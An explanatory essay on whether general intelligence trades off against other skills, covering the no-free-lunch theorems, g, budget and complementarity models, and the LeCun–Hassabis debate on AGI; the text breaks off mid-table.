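# Is There No Free Lunch in Intelligence? Trade-offs and Complementarities Between General Intelligence and Other Skills

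## What does "no free lunch in intelligence" claim?

"No free lunch in intelligence" is the idea that a person, an animal or a machine that is better at one kind of thinking must be worse at another. The phrase draws on an old saying about money and on the no-free-lunch theorems in computer science, which concern how learning methods compare when averaged over every possible problem. Most people who hold the idea don't know the theorems and are thinking of examples like the brilliant professor who can't run a meeting. Many others believe the opposite, that intelligence helps with almost everything and makes a person's other abilities more valuable.

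The two views clashed in a short exchange on LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and artificial intelligence. On 21 April 2022, a pseudonymous writer, tailcalled, posted *Are smart people's personal experiences biased against general intelligence?* The post's main example was Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare and extreme events and had called IQ "largely a pseudoscientific swindle" in the title of an article. Taleb argued that IQ tests capture only the abilities that suit academic problems, and are much less informative about problems with long tails, where a few rare outcomes bring enormous losses or gains.

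tailcalled's post argues that Taleb is wrong to claim that people who are good at well-defined tasks are bad at handling ill-defined risks. It says that he offers no evidence for this and that studies of IQ generally point the other way. The post grants that the claim has some intuitive appeal, because if there is no free lunch in intelligence, any skill should come with some weakness. The rest of the post explains how a clever person who picks clever friends might see a trade-off that doesn't exist.

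In the comments, a reader asked about the passing phrase: "can you make it more precise?" The reader objected that intelligence is more effective in combination with other skills, which sounds like a free lunch. The reply was a thought experiment about a maths test that gives points only for wrong answers, so whoever does best on ordinary tests does worst on this one.

By this point, "no free lunch in intelligence" had been used in at least two senses. The remark about Taleb concerned a disadvantage that real people might have when trading stocks, and the wrong-answer test concerned tasks that nobody sets. The reader's objection rested on a third idea, how much skills are worth in combination. All three could be right at once, so the thread couldn't settle the matter until someone separated them.

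### General intelligence and g

General intelligence is the ability to do well on many different cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, intelligence researcher Richard Haier described it in everyday terms as how well people reason and figure things out, and what they do when they don't know what to do.

The g factor, or g, is narrower and more technical. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, arithmetic, rotating shapes or remembering digits, tend to do well on the others. The g factor is the statistical factor that summarises these positive correlations. An IQ score is a person's result on a particular set of standardised tests, while g is what those tests are meant to measure, according to LessWrong's *IQ and g-factor* page.

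Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares intelligence to physical strength. Anyone who says that Mike Tyson is stronger than somebody's grandmother expects him to beat her with free weights, on a weight machine, and at many other things. The word "strength" is useful because these abilities go together, and using it doesn't require believing in a substance called strength. The case for talking about "intelligence" is the same.

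Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?* gives two possible explanations for why people's scores on different tests are correlated. Harmful mutations or faults in development might damage many mental mechanisms at once, leaving some people a little worse at everything. Or most complex tasks might draw on the same few mechanisms, which work better in some people than in others.

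The g factor is easily confused with general intelligence, but it describes differences among people. If everybody had exactly the same abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and g would vanish, even if nobody had become less intelligent. Nor does g measure how capable humans are in absolute terms. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, another LessWrong essay, points out that correlated abilities can all be poor. General intelligence also need not be universal. *General intelligence*, a reference page on the same site that treats the concept as separate from g, gives the example of a species that can work out how to launch probes to other planets but can't reverse the scrambling functions used in cryptography.

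### Correlations, trade-offs and complementarities

Two hypothetical advisers, Ruth and Colin, each see twenty tenants a month about disputes with landlords. Ruth is the better reasoner and finds the right answer in sixteen cases, but she is brusque, and only half of her clients act on her advice. Colin finds the right answer in ten, but he is good with people, and four in five of his clients act on his advice. If we assume for simplicity that clients can't tell good advice from bad, each adviser helps eight clients a month.

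These two people are not enough to show that reasoning and social skill trade off against each other, because a correlation is a pattern across many individuals. It is positive when people with more of one thing tend to have more of the other, and negative when they tend to have less. One commenter under the post by tailcalled wondered whether Taleb was a counterexample to his own claim, since he is smart and grew rich on long-tail problems. Another correctly replied that a correlation need not hold in every case, so one gifted trader could not refute a negative correlation.

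An agent faces a trade-off between two skills when it can gain in one only by losing in the other. *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition* (Del Giudice and Crespi, 2018) describes trade-offs as balances between traits that are each an advantage but that conflict. Its simplest example is speed against accuracy, since a person can decide faster by accepting more mistakes. Comparing Ruth with Colin can't show whether she faces a trade-off. She faces one if working on her manner with clients makes her analysis of the cases worse, but not if she learns to listen and still finds sixteen right answers.

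There is a complementarity between two skills when having more of one raises the gain from having more of the other. Suppose both advisers take a course in interviewing, and afterwards each persuades an extra one in ten of their clients to follow their advice. The course then helps one more person each month for Colin, who gives ten right answers, and 1.6 more for Ruth, who gives sixteen. Ruth gains more because she has more good advice for people to act on. Two skills are substitutes when having more of one lowers the gain from having more of the other. A superb memory and a habit of taking careful notes are probably substitutes, since someone who remembers everything gets little from the notes.

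Researchers can look for complementarities directly. One study tracked chess players through their careers to see how intelligence and practice combine, according to an abstract reposted by MindBlog (2019). If the two are complements, the more intelligent player gains more from an hour of practice, whereas if they are substitutes, the less intelligent player gains more and catches up by working.

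### Four claims in one phrase

With these terms in hand, the phrase comes apart into four claims.

The averaging claim is that no mind does better than any other on average across all logically possible tasks. In a world like ours, where wet days tend to follow wet days, a forecaster who always predicts that tomorrow's weather will be like today's does better than one who tosses a coin. She does worse than the coin-tosser in a world where the weather alternates between wet and dry each day. If every possible sequence of wet and dry days counts equally, the two forecasters are equally accurate on average.

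The budget claim is that time, energy, brain tissue or model capacity used for one skill isn't available for others. Model capacity is roughly how much an AI model of a given size can store and compute. When Ruth spends an evening on housing law, for example, she has less time to spend with other people.

People often treat the budget claim as too obvious to need an argument, and some take it much too far. The brain can be subject to trade-offs without there being one between any particular pair of traits, such as IQ and common sense. A reader made this point in the comments under Econlib's *A comment on my last post on political dispositions* (2009), replying to someone who had declared that no engineer had ever created a system free of trade-offs. To show that better reasoning comes at the expense of social skill, somebody has to name a resource that both skills use and show that the person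 has none of it to spare. If Ruth currently wastes some of her evenings, she can use them to get better at both.

The correlation claim is that people who are better at one skill tend to be better at another (the positive version) or worse at it (the negative version). The folk belief about absent-minded professors is a negative version. *Clever sillies*, a 2009 editorial in the journal *Medical Hypotheses*, bluntly states that people with high IQs often lack common sense, especially in dealing with other people. Ruth would fit that description, but the claim is about people in general, and it could be false even if every reader knows someone like her.

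The complementarity claim is that intelligence is worth more to people who also have other skills. A doctor's brilliant diagnosis does much more good if she can also persuade the patient to take the tablets. A reader raised this claim in the LessWrong thread as an objection to the phrase "no free lunch in intelligence". It does contradict the idea that intelligence and other skills are merely substitutes, but skills can be "more effective in combination" without being free. A left shoe is nearly worthless without the right one, yet each still costs money to make.

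### Why the four are independent

An argument for one of these claims doesn't settle the others, though people who argue about the phrase tend to treat it as if it did. Suppose, in the advice bureau, that Ruth is better than Colin at both parts of the job. She still finds sixteen right answers, but three quarters of her clients now act on them, so she helps twelve. Colin finds ten, half of his clients act on them, and he helps five. Suppose also that the bureau's other advisers fall on the line between them, so anyone better at reasoning is also better with people. Across the staff, the two skills then have a perfect positive correlation.

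Every adviser in this bureau has one free evening a week to spend on either housing law or practice interviews. The two skills therefore compete for each adviser's time, even though they rise together across the staff. They also still raise each other's value, since winning over one more client in ten gains Ruth 1.6 people a month and Colin one. The averaging claim could be true as well. Ruth's lead would disappear if we averaged over all imaginable countries, including those where the law is the reverse of what any sensible reading of the statutes would suggest, but her clients don't live in those countries.

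A negative correlation can also appear without any trade-off. If we return to the original figures, with Ruth brusque and Colin charming, and the bureau only hires people who help at least eight clients a month while the very best applicants all go to better-paid jobs, its staff will show a negative correlation between reasoning and social skill. People who are poor at both never got in, and people who are excellent at both went elsewhere. The hiring produces this pattern, even though no adviser has given up any social skill to become a better reasoner. This is close to the mechanism that tailcalled proposed for Taleb's impression of clever people.

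If most complex tasks rely on the same few mental mechanisms, people in whom those mechanisms work well will do well on most tests, so scores on different tests will be positively correlated. But nobody can use one mechanism fully for two tasks at once. Shared mechanisms could therefore produce both a positive correlation across people and a trade-off within each person.

### Why the answer matters

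An employer who believes the negative correlation claim would see a candidate's sharp reasoning in an interview as a warning about how she'll treat customers. An employer who believes only the budget claim has no such reason to worry, because candidates have different budgets. Some have had more time, better teaching or better health, and may have put more into both skills than their rivals put into either. If the complementarity claim is true for the job in question, the employer should care most about finding both skills in one person, or getting people with one skill each to work together.

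Views about how much to admire cleverness depend less than they may seem to on the correlation between intelligence and other skills. *Against the smarts fetish*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is partly a list of qualities that sheer smartness may help with but can't replace, such as being good at scrutinising one's own ideas. It also relays the economist Robin Hanson's remark that he cares much more about who is the most accomplished than about who is the smartest. A reader can accept all of this without thinking that smart people are any worse than others at examining their own ideas. Even if the correlation were positive and fairly strong, the list would still give a reason to look for the other qualities separately.

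For machines, the dispute is over whether one system can be good at nearly everything. Some people take the averaging claim as proof that it can't. *What are the no free lunch theorems*, a February 2025 explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers that a general-purpose machine only has to perform well in our universe, which is far from random. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* raises a more modest worry, that a generalist might be far weaker than a specialist in each field, but also suggests a response, which is to build the generalist by networking specialists together. The advice bureau could do the same. With the original figures, if Ruth works out the answers and Colin talks to the clients, they help about thirteen of every twenty people, while either of them alone would help eight.

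Kevin Kelly, in *Wired*, and Erik Hoel, on his blog, have also argued from biology, using the constraints on evolved minds to cast doubt on the danger from superintelligent machines. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay written in reply, argues that this confuses limits on organic brains with limits on intelligence in general. The disagreement is about the budget claim, specifically about whose budget is limited. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on food, while a company can add capacity by buying more chips for as long as its money lasts. But once a model's size is fixed, its capacity is fixed too, and skills might compete for it much as law and interviewing compete for Ruth's evening.

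The correlation claim matters more to people choosing among finished models. If models that are better at one task are usually better at the rest, a buyer can use a single ranking. If they aren't, a firm that needs to draft contracts and write software will have to test every model on both tasks.

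## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove about minds and machines?

The averaging claim is the only one of the four with a mathematical proof. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proves a version of it for learning from labelled examples, and *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves another for searching through many options to find a good one.

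In the no-free-lunch theorems, a learning algorithm is any fixed rule that turns examples into predictions. It could be a computer program or a person who would always draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, doubt that the results cover everyday human reasoning, which may depend on informal judgements that no rule captures. We are most likely to learn something about minds from the theorems if we set that doubt aside and assume that people follow fixed rules.

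### Three plums

Suppose an orchard grows red, yellow and black plums, and all plums of one colour taste the same, either sour (0) or sweet (1). There are eight possible combinations of tastes. A visitor tastes a red plum and a yellow one, then guesses the taste of the black ones. If the first two taste the same, she guesses that the black ones match them. If they differ, she guesses sweet.

| Red, yellow, black | Her guess for black | Right? | Equal weights | Weights favouring plums that all taste alike |
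|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | no | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | no | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | yes | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | no | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | yes | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | no | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | yes | 1/8 | 1/4 |

If the red, yellow and black plums in an orchard can each be either sweet or sour, there are eight possible orchards. A visitor who tastes a red plum and a yellow one, then guesses the taste of the black ones, will be right in exactly four of the eight, whichever of the sixteen possible rules she uses. If the red and yellow plums are both sour, two orchards fit what she knows, one with sour black plums and one with sweet, so any guess is right in one and wrong in the other. The same is true for the other three pairs of tastes.

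Wolpert's theorem extends this to any finite number of inputs, and to cases where the same input can have different labels on different occasions. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states that, on average over all probability distributions, no classifier does better than random guessing on the test set.

The proof depends on giving every orchard equal weight and scoring only the plums that nobody has tasted. If the red and yellow plums counted too, a visitor who remembered their taste would beat one who forgot it.

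The simple version of the theorem also assumes that mistakes in both directions are equally bad. Suppose the plums were mushrooms, and eating a poisonous one was a hundred times worse than passing up a safe one. "Never eat it" would then do far better on average than "always eat it", even if we gave equal weight to every possible forest. That is a free lunch of a sort, though it takes no intelligence to get, since the rule ignores all the evidence. The simple theorem therefore doesn't apply to the problems that most interest Taleb, in which a few mistakes are ruinous.

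Now suppose that plums in the same orchard tend to taste alike. Say the all-sour and all-sweet orchards have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. In the last column, the rows where the visitor is right add up to 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4, or 2/3. Someone who always guesses the opposite is right only 1/3 of the time.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives the same calculation in general form. One list of numbers describes how well an algorithm does on each possible problem, and another gives the probability of meeting each problem. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the algorithm's expected performance. An algorithm does well when it succeeds on the problems that are likely to come up.

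The visitor's rule works in the second case because it assumes that plums of different colours tend to taste alike. A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lead it to prefer some generalisations from its data to others. Without one, it would have no reason to guess anything about the black plums. *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019), a blog post, criticises researchers for using Wolpert's result to show that one model can't be the best at everything. It argues that the result's actual lesson is roughly that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions.

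### Drilling for water

A searcher, unlike our visitor, chooses what to look at next. Suppose a farmer has ten places where she could drill a well, and the water under each lies at one of a hundred possible depths. There are then 100^10 possible farms. A search algorithm is a rule that takes the results from the sites already drilled and picks a new one. Wolpert and Macready proved that for any two such rules, a₁ and a₂,

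Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here f is a possible farm, m is the number of wells drilled so far, and d is the list of depths found. The sum runs over all farms, so the equation means that if every farm is equally likely, all drilling rules have the same chance of producing any given list of results. Whatever the farmer found in her first three holes, the water under each remaining site is equally likely to be at any of the hundred depths. If she wants shallow water, she does no better on average by drilling next to her best hole than next to her worst. On real land, neighbouring sites tend to have water at similar depths, so drilling near the best hole is a good idea.

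The theorem leaves out much of what people mean by intelligence. For a farmer drilling for water, Wolpert and Macready count only the number of different sites drilled and exclude clock time, so a farmer who takes a minute to choose each site is equal to one who takes ten years. They also assume that the searcher learns about the problem only by trying things, so the theorem doesn't cover a geologist who can work out from the rock where the water must be. The theorem also doesn't make methods interchangeable, because one method can win by a wide margin on a few problems and lose narrowly on many others.

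Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* summarises later work on when the result holds for a smaller set of equally likely problems. All search methods tie on such a set if and only if it is closed under permutation, meaning that if a farm is in the set, so is every farm made by shuffling its depths among its sites.

Very few sets are like this. With three sites that are each either wet or dry, there are eight possible farms and 255 non-empty sets of them. A set is closed only if, for each number of wet sites from none to three, it contains either all the farms with that number or none of them. Only 15 of the 255 sets are closed, and Igel and Toussaint report that the share becomes negligible for larger problems. They also think the classes of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to be closed. A set of farms where neighbouring sites have similar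 depths isn't closed, because shuffling the depths would destroy the similarity.

### The test that rewards wrong answers

In the LessWrong thread, someone answered the request for precision with the wrong-answer test. Suppose Ruth and Colin sit a true-or-false maths test with twenty questions. Ruth gets sixteen right, and Colin gets ten by guessing. They then sit a second test that looks the same, but the marker secretly gives points for wrong answers. Ruth scores four and Colin scores ten, so each has twenty points across the two tests.

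Another participant objected that someone who can identify right answers can also identify wrong ones, by elimination. The objection is correct if Ruth knows the goal. If the marker tells her that only wrong answers count, she reverses all her answers and scores sixteen again, while Colin still scores ten. Over one ordinary test and one announced wrong-answer test, she beats him 32 to 20, because her knowledge of maths is useful for either goal.

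The theorem still holds because it also counts tests in which the announcement is a lie. The marker can announce either goal, honestly or dishonestly, which makes four cases. If Ruth believes the announcement, she scores sixteen in the two honest cases and four in the two dishonest ones, so her average is ten, the same as Colin's. The objection is convincing because we expect instructions to be honest most of the time, but that expectation is an assumption about the world.

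Feedback would help Ruth as well. If the marker showed her the score after each question, she would soon see a run of zeros and learn to reverse her answers. The reply in the thread conceded this and said that the task would then have to be "anti-inductive", meaning that its feedback would always mislead the learner.

An example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald shows that such a task exists for every learner. Somebody eats oatmeal every morning and predicts beforehand whether it will be tasty, knowing only how it was on previous days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. A person who expects tasty oatmeal on the first day, and then the same as the day before, is always right if all three bowls are tasty and always wrong if they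 go bad, good, bad. A cook can make any rule fail every day by working out its prediction each morning and serving the opposite.

To fool someone every day, though, the cook has to know the rule that person uses to predict breakfast. The same breakfasts are perfectly predictable to someone with a different rule, and fooling a person who notices more kinds of pattern takes a more elaborate deception. There is no reason to expect breakfasts to follow such a sequence unless someone is trying to fool the eater. If there are real tasks on which more able people do worse, they must exist for some other reason, and the theorems don't show whether there are any.

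### Should every possible world count equally?

With equal weights, the visitor to the orchard learns nothing from her two plums. If both are sour, the black ones are still equally likely to be sour or sweet. Earlier computer scientists had pointed out that a uniform average describes a universe in which learning is impossible, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald take up this criticism. Since nothing can be learned in such a universe, it isn't very surprising that all learners are equally good there.

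Wolpert accepted that real problems are not uniformly distributed, and that some algorithms therefore do better in practice. But he didn't think this entitles anyone to prefer a particular algorithm. If we take the orchards where similar plums were likely and swap the taste of the black plums in each, the weights are still unequal, but the visitor's rule is now right only 1/3 of the time. Wolpert argues that for every set of weights that favours one algorithm, a corresponding set favours its rival, so showing that the world is non-uniform doesn't tell us which algorithm to use. He concludes that people who use an algorithm have to justify it by showing that the real weights suit it.

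Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this repeats the original assumption one level up. Counting all sets of weights equally needs a justification, just as counting all orchards equally did. They think Wolpert has to provide one and hasn't. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of the objective probability of a whole learning situation, as if universes were drawn at random.

A weaker result survives their criticism, and it doesn't rely on an average. For every algorithm that takes only data as its input, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. The visitor fails in the orchard where red and yellow plums are sour and black ones are sweet, while someone who always guesses sweet succeeds there. So no such algorithm is universal, but this doesn't mean they are all equally good.

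Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard machine learning methods take as input both data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules chosen in advance. One such method picks the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples seen so far. If the set of candidates isn't too rich, learning theorists can prove that with enough randomly drawn examples this method will do nearly as well as the best candidate, whatever the world is like. They can't prove this about a method that picks the candidate with the most mistakes. So one method can be better than another, relative to any model that both use.

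The guarantee doesn't extend to the model itself, because the best candidate in a bad set may be useless. A follow-up paper, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), states explicitly that no choice of model has an absolute justification.

### Learning in a world with simple patterns

Nobody can prove in advance that the world suits a particular learner, but people can investigate whether it does by observing it. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, examined the data that machine-learning researchers use. They measured it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given piece of data. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because the program would have to contain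 nearly the whole list.

If all strings of 0s and 1s are equally likely, hardly any of them can be compressed. The probability that a string of n digits has a complexity of n − k or less is at most 2^(1−k). For k = 11 this is 1/1024, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by eleven digits or more, however long the strings are. A uniform average over all problems is therefore almost entirely an average over problems with no pattern to find. Goldblum and colleagues used this to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels on a large dataset are random, no model of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing on them, because it would have to store the labels and is too small to do so.

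Real datasets turned out to be very different from uniformly random ones. The researchers trained neural networks to predict the labels in several tables of data and two collections of small photographs, then used the trained networks to compress the labels. The photograph labels compressed well enough to rule out, with extremely high confidence, that they were uniformly random. The researchers also took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and gave the images to a network designed for photographs. The network still predicted well, although the images had none of the spatial structure that such a network is designed to use.

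The networks themselves favoured simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that the language model GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula got more complex, and larger versions of the model preferred simple sequences more strongly than smaller ones. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with randomly set parameters, were more likely to produce repetitive strings than irregular ones. This preference suits the real datasets, which also have regular patterns.

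These results suggest that one learner can have a useful bias across many fields. In another experiment, the researchers combined a small image network, which did well with few examples, and a large one, which did well with many. They added a penalty that favoured the small one unless the data required the large one. The combination did well on both small and large datasets. They also calculated that if a researcher chose among a hundred million models by testing them on 20,000 held-back examples, the chosen model's error on new data would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error.

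The evidence is limited because these datasets are not a random sample of the world. People mostly collect data where they expect to find a pattern. However, most problems anyone wants a mind or a machine to solve are also ones that people care about.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems "should play no part" in discussions about which inductive biases to build into a model. Wolpert objects to a similar argument, saying that others who use algorithmic complexity to escape the theorems simply assume a particular set of weights. He is right that neither a theorem nor a definition can show that the world is simple. But Goldblum and colleagues measured the data instead of relying on a definition. Measurements won't persuade someone who doubts that past regularities are any guide to the future, but that doubt applies equally to everyday expectations, such as that bread will still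 be nourishing tomorrow.

### Failure without an average

In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, the philosopher Gordon Belot (2020) removes the disputed weights from the argument. He imagines a learner who sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and guesses each digit before it appears. In the simplest version, the learner succeeds if it is always right from some point on.

When a learner succeeds on a sequence, every digit after its last mistake matches its guess, so the digits up to that mistake determine the rest. We can list all the finite strings of digits, starting with the shortest, so we can also list all the sequences on which the learner succeeds. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that nobody can list all the infinite sequences. Every learner therefore fails on incomparably more sequences than it succeeds on.

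Belot also tried an easier standard, which lets the learner keep making mistakes as long as they become vanishingly rare. The sequences on which it succeeds are then too numerous to list, but they are still negligible in a technical sense used to compare infinite sets. He reached a related result when both the learner and Nature had to follow rules that a computer program could carry out, so his conclusion doesn't rest only on sequences that no program could generate. But it still counts every sequence as one more case, however long its shortest program is, and a learner in a world where sequences with short programs are more likely would meet a very different mix.

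Some of Belot's results undermine the popular idea that a learner can do better in some situations only by doing worse in others. He shows that for some kinds of learner, every method has an "evil twin" that succeeds only where the first one fails. But for other kinds, every method has a rival that succeeds everywhere the first does and in other places too, so no method is the best. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this second kind of result goes against Wolpert's claim that all algorithms are equivalent.

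### Is human intelligence general?

People have since used the theorems to argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Whether the theorems rule it out depends on what a general system has to be good at. Hernández-Orallo (2019) explains in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that if every possible pattern of outputs is equally likely, the theorems apply and the idea of general intelligence fails. He also describes an alternative that treats tasks as programs and gives more weight to the simpler ones, so that some agents can be better than others in general.

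In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, given the learner's prior knowledge and experience. He argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a particular task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. Chess skill is a sign of intelligence in people because they must use general abilities to learn the game, but a program that plays chess well may be unable to do anything else.

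Under Chollet's definition, the visitor's success with plums doesn't by itself show that she is clever, since she may have arrived with a lucky assumption. A fair comparison would give two learners similar assumptions and experience and see which learns more from the same plums. His test, a set of abstract puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, therefore relies on knowledge close to what humans are born with. He doesn't claim to measure learning ability over all possible tasks, so the theorems don't undermine his definition.

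Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, went further in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that humans' belief in their own generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, saying humans "suck" at it because they don't have enough memory to search the tree of possible moves.

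Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that, in practice, the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it is learning. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines (idealised computers with unlimited memory), so in principle they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

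LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They say that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have finite time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They write, "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind ..."

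This argument mixes two kinds of blind spot. Most possible problems have no pattern, so failing at them doesn't count against humans. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* remarks that people would be hopeless at predicting a random complicated Turing machine, and a reader commented that nothing with limited computing power could do it. Chess, which computers play far better than people, is a much better example for LeCun's side, as is echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues also mention. These cases show that human abilities are uneven. But LeCun attributed human weakness at chess to a shortage of memory, which is a resource limit and has nothing to do with an average over all problems.

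Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar jump when they use the theorem against definitions of AGI. They first cite Wolpert and Macready for the claim that no single algorithm works best for every problem, then reframe this as a point about energy. A system that spends a finite amount of energy on a few tasks will outperform one that spreads it over infinitely many, because the second has almost nothing to spend on each. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which would hold even for learners with unlimited energy. The energy argument also assumes that learning one task does little for the others. If a hundred tasks all require reading, a system only has to learn to read once. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share a structure and hurt when they compete.

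Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to outperform humans at anything humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would judge it by how fast it learns new skills. The word "useful" excludes an infinity of pointless tasks, and excluding those also keeps the theorems from applying. For the same reason, the theorems don't apply to a definition of AGI that covers only what humans can do, or only work that people would pay for. Goldfeder and colleagues reject such definitions as inconsistent, since a system limited to some tasks isn't truly general. To the objection that this is only a quarrel about a word, they reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. That may be so, but the theorems don't help to choose between the two terms.

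In its 2025 explainer, AISafety.info points out that a machine has to work in only one universe. It also argues that the tasks on which a good algorithm does worse than its rivals may be completely random or designed to trick it, and that doing worse on those doesn't matter. In its view, outperforming humans across the board would require a different kind of generality from the one the theorems rule out.

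This reply is right about the theorems, but it doesn't show that such a machine can be built, or that one system would be the best way to do it. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls the theorems "uninteresting" for the same reason, and asks whether some more restrictive result might hold for the tasks that people do care about. None of the work described here proves one.

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that it makes no sense to call a system generally intelligent without saying which tasks it faces, how often each comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system has. On this view, the claim that a system is general in every possible setting is undefined rather than false. If LeCun and Hassabis specified these details, they would probably still disagree, but no longer because each had a different set of tasks in mind.

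### What an average leaves out

Majumdar's list includes resources, but the theorems compare complete learners or searchers without accounting for the resources used to make them. Wolpert's results would be the same whether or not skills compete for a person's time or a model's capacity.

The theorems also don't cover how much skills are worth in combination. They concern the average score of a learner's predictions, or of the options a searcher has tried, and that average includes no term for one ability making another more valuable.

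A toy example in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* includes both of these missing pieces. It scores social, spatial and scientific intelligence from 0 to 100 and multiplies the three scores to get a mind's overall power. Multiplying makes the skills complements, since a gain in one adds more power when the others are high. The example assumes that minds with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) would take equal effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised mind is the most powerful, even though the skills are complements. But if the same effort could also produce a mind that scored (14, 14, 14), that generalist would be the most powerful, at 2,744. Finding out which minds take equal effort to build would require studying how real abilities develop.

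## How can the claim be stated so that evidence could refute it?

Anyone who looks for trade-offs among real abilities has to decide beforehand what would count as finding none. Suppose someone believes that clever people always have a compensating weakness. If he meets a clever woman who is also sociable, healthy and good with money, he can say that her weakness must be in something nobody has measured yet. He can say this however many abilities researchers test, so their results can never refute his belief.

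Del Giudice and Crespi sort the desirable properties of any system that performs a function into four kinds: performance, efficiency, robustness and flexibility. They write that improving a system on one front "will typically worsen it in other ways". A person who learns to answer faster without making more mistakes might therefore have lost flexibility, and so cope less well with unfamiliar questions. Checking for this loss tests the claim only if the researcher names flexibility in advance. Otherwise, even a careful researcher could keep looking until something got worse and count that as the trade-off.

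The averaging claim is a theorem, so observations can only test whether its equal weights fit our world. The other three claims are about the world itself, so each needs a formula and an observation that would count against it.

### Budgets and shares

Suppose each adviser at the tenants' bureau has some number of hours a year for study, A. She puts a share of them, B, into housing law and the rest into interviewing. Every hour adds one point to the skill she spends it on, so

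law = A × B

interviewing = A × (1 − B)

The strictest form of the budget claim is that the two scores always add up to A. If an adviser's hours are fixed, she can gain a point in law only by losing one in interviewing.

The biologists van Noordwijk and de Jong introduced this model in 1986 in their work on life histories, meaning how organisms divide their resources between things like growth, survival and offspring. An animal that puts more food into eggs should have less left for its own survival, but animals that put more into one often put more into the other. In the model, this happens because some animals get more food than others. Similarly, rich families tend to spend more than poor ones on both houses and cars, even though a pound spent on one can't be spent on the other.

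If Ruth has 130 hours and splits them evenly, she scores 65 in law and 65 in interviewing. If Colin has 80 hours and puts 55% of them into law, he scores 44 and 36. Ruth is better at both skills, but either of them would have to give up one point in interviewing to gain one more in law.

To find the pattern across many advisers, we need the covariance of the two skills, which always has the same sign as their correlation. Writing E for the average over all advisers,

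Cov = E[law × interviewing] − E[law] × E[interviewing]

Assume that A and B are independent, so that an adviser's number of hours tells us nothing about how she divides them. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the first part is E[A²] × E[B(1 − B)]. If m is the average share that goes to law, E[B(1 − B)] equals m(1 − m) − Var(B), where Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The part to subtract is E[A]² × m(1 − m). Since E[A²] − E[A]² is Var(A), the result is

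Cov = Var(A) × m(1 − m) − Var(B) × E[A²]

Differences in how many hours people have make the correlation between the two skills more positive, while differences in how people divide their hours make it more negative. The correlation's sign depends on which effect is larger.

Let A have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and let the average share be one half. Then Var(A) is 225 and E[A²] is 10,225. Both skills have the same score variance here, so the correlation is the covariance divided by that variance.

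| Standard deviation of the share B | Covariance | Variance of each skill | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.3 | 56.3 | +1.00 |
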